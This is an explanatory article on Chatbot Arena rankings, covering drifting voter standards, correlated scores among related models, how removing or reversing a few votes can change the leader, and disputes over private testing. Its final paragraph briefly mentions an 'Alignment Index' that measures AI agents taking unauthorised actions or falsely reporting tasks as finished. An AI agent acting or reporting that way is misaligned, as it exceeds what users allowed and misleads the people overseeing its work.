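People often complain that a chatbot has got worse, sometimes because the company has changed it, but users may also have come to expect more. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, separated the two explanations by studying Arena votes on models that had not changed. Some were dated versions that companies keep fixed, such as gpt-4-0613, and others were models with published weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The data contained 1,260,967 votes on pairs of these models, cast from May 2023 to August 2024.

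For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, and their overall share went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

When people picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about 66.5% of the time, with no upward or downward trend. The 95% interval for the change over the period includes shifts of up to 1.9 points in either direction, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. In 2023, the stronger model's share had dropped by as much as nine points, but few people were voting then, and they were comparing a small set of early models.

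A voter's standards can rise without changing how she ranks two answers. Suppose she privately scores them 7 and 6 out of 10 and accepts anything above 5. She votes for the first answer. A year later, she gives both the same scores but accepts only 8 or more, so she clicks "both are bad". If she had to choose, she would still pick the first.

The crowd changed during these months, and that alone could have made the votes harsher. Suppose everyone in January rejects 10% of pairs, and by June newcomers who reject 30% have replaced half of them. The overall rate has doubled to 20%, although nobody has become stricter. Comparing each person's later votes with their own earlier ones removes this effect, because the people who stayed still reject 10%.

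Chen and colleagues made this comparison for 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month. The rate of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month within the same identifier. It rose by 2.30 points when the same identifier judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, although that figure comes from only 11,642 votes. The chance that a newcomer's first recorded vote was "both are bad" also rose, by 1.25 points for each later month of arrival.

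An identifier comes from a network address, so it may represent a household or an office rather than one person. People may also have started asking harder questions. The data did not include the text of the prompts, but included their language, length and seven labels for difficulty. After the researchers adjusted for these, the rise was still 1.57 points a month, and on easy English prompts it was 1.30. Harder questions therefore seem to explain only part of the rise, unless they became harder in ways the labels missed.

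A typical model on the site in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against one from May 2023, yet visitors rejected both answers about equally often in the two months (20.6% and 19.4%). Chen and colleagues think voters gradually got used to better AI. People were no harsher just after seeing a better model, so a single strong opponent did not cause the change. The votes can't show whether people raised their standards or learned to spot more flaws.

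A developer can use unchanged models to measure how much voters' standards have shifted. Suppose that over six months, the share of "both are bad" votes rises from 15% to 22% in comparisons involving a new model, and by six points in comparisons between unchanged models. The shift in standards would then account for six of the seven points, leaving one to explain.

Chen and colleagues tested this method on 18 frozen models, correcting each one using only pairs that did not include it. The average rise shrank from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The method corrects judgments of whether an answer is acceptable, which do not affect the order of the leaderboard. The correction matters more for training data, because a "good" or "bad" label from 2023 reflects a different standard from the same label in 2024.

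### Close relatives

Arena gives each AI model one score, which has to predict that model's results against every opponent. In 1960, the economist Gerard Debreu explained why similar options can cause problems for single-score methods, using an example of two recordings of the same piece of music that later writers retold with buses.

A commuter is equally happy to travel by car or by red bus. If the city adds a blue bus that differs from the red one only in colour, the commuter should still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses. Luce's choice axiom instead predicts that each option will get a third of the trips, as it did for the serious summary and the two funny ones.

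Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes can't test this directly, but they can test a related prediction that near-copies should win or lose against each other more decisively than their scores imply. A choice between a car and a bus depends on many differences that people value differently. If two buses are identical except that one is slightly faster, nearly everyone will choose the faster one, even though the extra speed hardly affects how it compares with a car.

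Bakshi and colleagues tested this by adding a multiplier, *k*, to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = *k* × (*s*ᴬ − *s*ᴮ)

They set *k* to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for three kinds of related models. A *k* of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57% and one of 70% to 76%. The table shows the estimates from the 1.8 million votes up to August 2024 and from 135,634 votes on newer models in 2025.

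| Relationship | 2024, ties dropped | 2024, ties as half wins | 2025, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against shared opponents implied it would win 60.3%.

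One explanation, consistent with Thurstone's model, is that two related AI systems tend to do well or badly on the same prompts. Part of the variation in people's impressions is therefore common to both and cancels out in a comparison, which makes the gap between their scores clearer. Differences in taste between voters could produce the same pattern.

The effect is smaller when ties count as half wins, as they do in Arena. Versions of the same model also tie more often than unrelated models do (44% of votes compared with 35%, counting "both are bad" as a tie). People either rate two related models as equal or have a fairly clear favourite.

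Correcting for family relationships between models barely changed the leaderboard. The average model moved by 2.2 points and no model moved by more than 8, because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. Related models also stayed in the same order.

The predicted odds between related models did change. In votes not used for fitting, these odds were about 9% too close to even on the log-odds scale, so a prediction of 60% should have been about 61%. That matters little to someone choosing between companies, but a developer may want to know how often a new version beats the old one. The best way to find out is to compare them directly. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within three percentage points, while votes against other models left an error of about 2.5 points no matter how many there were.

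A further test covered the three-option version of the problem, with AI judges in place of people. The judges saw one model's answer, an unrelated rival's answer, and a third answer from either a relative of the first model or another unrelated model. With the relative present, the rival's odds against the first answer were about 10% higher, as the bus example predicts. Within individual prompts, however, the effect shrank to about 3% and could have been due to chance. Some of the overall effect may therefore arise because related models do well on the same prompts, rather than because they take votes from each other.

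### How few votes decide first place

A ranking built from tens of thousands of votes can depend on a handful of them. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes for the most influential ones. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' scores, removed the votes with the largest effect, and refitted the scores to confirm the result.

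Removing two votes was enough to move GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview, which had led narrowly. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets have a large influence on the ranking because the statistical model behind it gives them a low probability. Losing to an opponent that a model should beat 95% of the time lowers its score nearly twice as much as losing to an equal.

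This result is for the worst possible choice of votes to remove, so it doesn't mean that losing two random votes would change the leader. Rankings based on other data can be similarly sensitive. In a set of 109,892 basketball games, removing 17 was enough to swap the top two teams. The number of removals needed depends mainly on how close the top two are and how much data there is. For a model with 20,000 decisive votes against evenly matched opponents, removing one loss raises its score by less than 0.02 points, so closing a seven-point gap would take about 400 removals.

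*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the test from removing votes to reversing and adding them. On the same 57,477 votes, reversing three was enough to change the leader. Its method needed five removals to change the leader, while Huang and colleagues needed two, so such counts are not always the smallest possible.

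They also used Kendall's tau to measure changes to the whole order. Thirty random changes to the votes barely affected it, while carefully chosen ones had a clear effect. A stricter test counted a change of rank only if the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped. Changing a rank by this standard took about 13 times as many altered votes on average, but altering less than 5% of the votes was still enough in several of the data sets. A range of ranks is therefore much more reliable than an exact position, and a model with a narrow lead is best described as tied for first.

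People can also cast dishonest votes to help or harm a model, which is one reason for Arena to filter out unusual voting patterns.

### The "leaderboard illusion" dispute

Honest votes can still produce a misleading ranking if some companies have advantages in how Arena tests their models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, made four main charges:

- Some companies tested models privately and made only selected scores public.
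- Companies with proprietary models received much more Arena data than developers of open models.
- That data allowed companies to tune their models to what Arena's voters like.
- Arena stopped showing many models without telling their developers, which made the rankings less reliable.

Private testing can inflate a score even if nobody cheats. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, with 1,000 votes each. Their scores will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The highest-scoring version will score about 17 points too high on average, which is more than twice the gap between first and second place in November 2026.

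Arena defends private testing as useful to both AI companies and the public. In its FAQ, Arena argues that companies already compare many versions privately, and that testing them on the site gives the public an early look and a say in which ones go forward. As of April 2026, Arena let every company test several versions before release, as far as its system could handle them, and privately shared the results and data from the conversations with the company.

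Arena's rules partly address the problem of lucky scores. The leaderboard includes only models that are available to the public or about to be. Since September 2025, if a company tested a model anonymously before releasing it, Arena has marked the model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. New votes correct for luck because a version that won by chance will not keep winning. If the old votes stay in the total, some of the luck remains, in proportion to their share of the votes.

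A company that tests more versions sees more conversations with Arena's visitors and can learn more about what they like, and new votes don't remove this advantage. Even when private tests are offered to everyone, they are less useful to a small research group that has only one version to test.

Arena still samples models unevenly and relies on the weights in its scoring formula to compensate. It also retires models, for example when a newer one in the same series comes out, and now keeps a public list of those it has removed from voting.

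A public list of retired models answers the complaint about secrecy, but retiring models may still make the scores less accurate. If a single score predicted a model's results against every opponent, it wouldn't matter which opponents remained. In practice, a retired model's old votes come from different prompts and from stricter or more lenient voters. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that removing an influential model and all its votes could reorder many of the others.

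Arena also has a commercial interest. The Next Web (2026) reported that it earns its revenue by selling detailed evaluations to businesses and AI companies, including the kind of companies whose systems it ranks. This is not evidence that the scores are biased. Outsiders can check the scoring method because Arena has published its code and some of its data, but they can't tell from the code how many versions a company tried before releasing one.

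### What voters don't notice

Voters can judge whether an answer is clear, pleasant and close to what they wanted, but they often can't tell whether it is true, especially if they asked because they didn't know. A model doesn't lose votes for an invented reference or a subtle mistake in a proof if voters don't notice it.

Bakshi and colleagues note that the 2024 paper introducing Chatbot Arena found that its votes agreed with those of experts. This is reassuring about typical prompts, but two groups can agree on most votes and still rank models differently. Suppose 20% of model A's answers contain an error that visitors to the site miss, compared with 2% of model B's. Visitors like A's style and choose it 55% of the time. Experts have the same taste but always reject an answer with an error if the other one is correct. The two groups would agree on about 88% of votes, but visitors would rank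 A first, while experts would choose B 55% of the time.

Huang and colleagues also compared Arena with MT-bench, which uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. Changing the top model on MT-bench required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, compared with 0.003% on Arena. They suggest that the expert judges and better questions made the ranking more stable. But when an AI model judged MT-bench answers, changing the top model still required removing 1.7% of the votes, so expert judging can't fully explain the difference. MT-bench also compared only six models, which probably left wider gaps between them. A stable ranking can still be wrong if the judges all miss the same errors.

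In November 2025, Arena tried to make its prompts more demanding by adding a leaderboard for expert-level questions, which make up about 5.5% of all its prompts. But the people who vote on the answers may not be experts. A doctor asking about a rare drug interaction may catch a mistake that a patient asking the same question would miss.

The company has also begun to measure AI behaviour that a visitor may never see. In June 2026, it launched a leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and running code. Besides people's votes, the leaderboard tracks what happens during the work, including how often users have to correct the agent. In October, the company launched an "Alignment Index", which covers failures such as taking unauthorised actions or falsely reporting a task as finished. At least one of the agent measures now relies on an AI judge to decide whether a command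 failed, so its accuracy depends on what that judge can detect.
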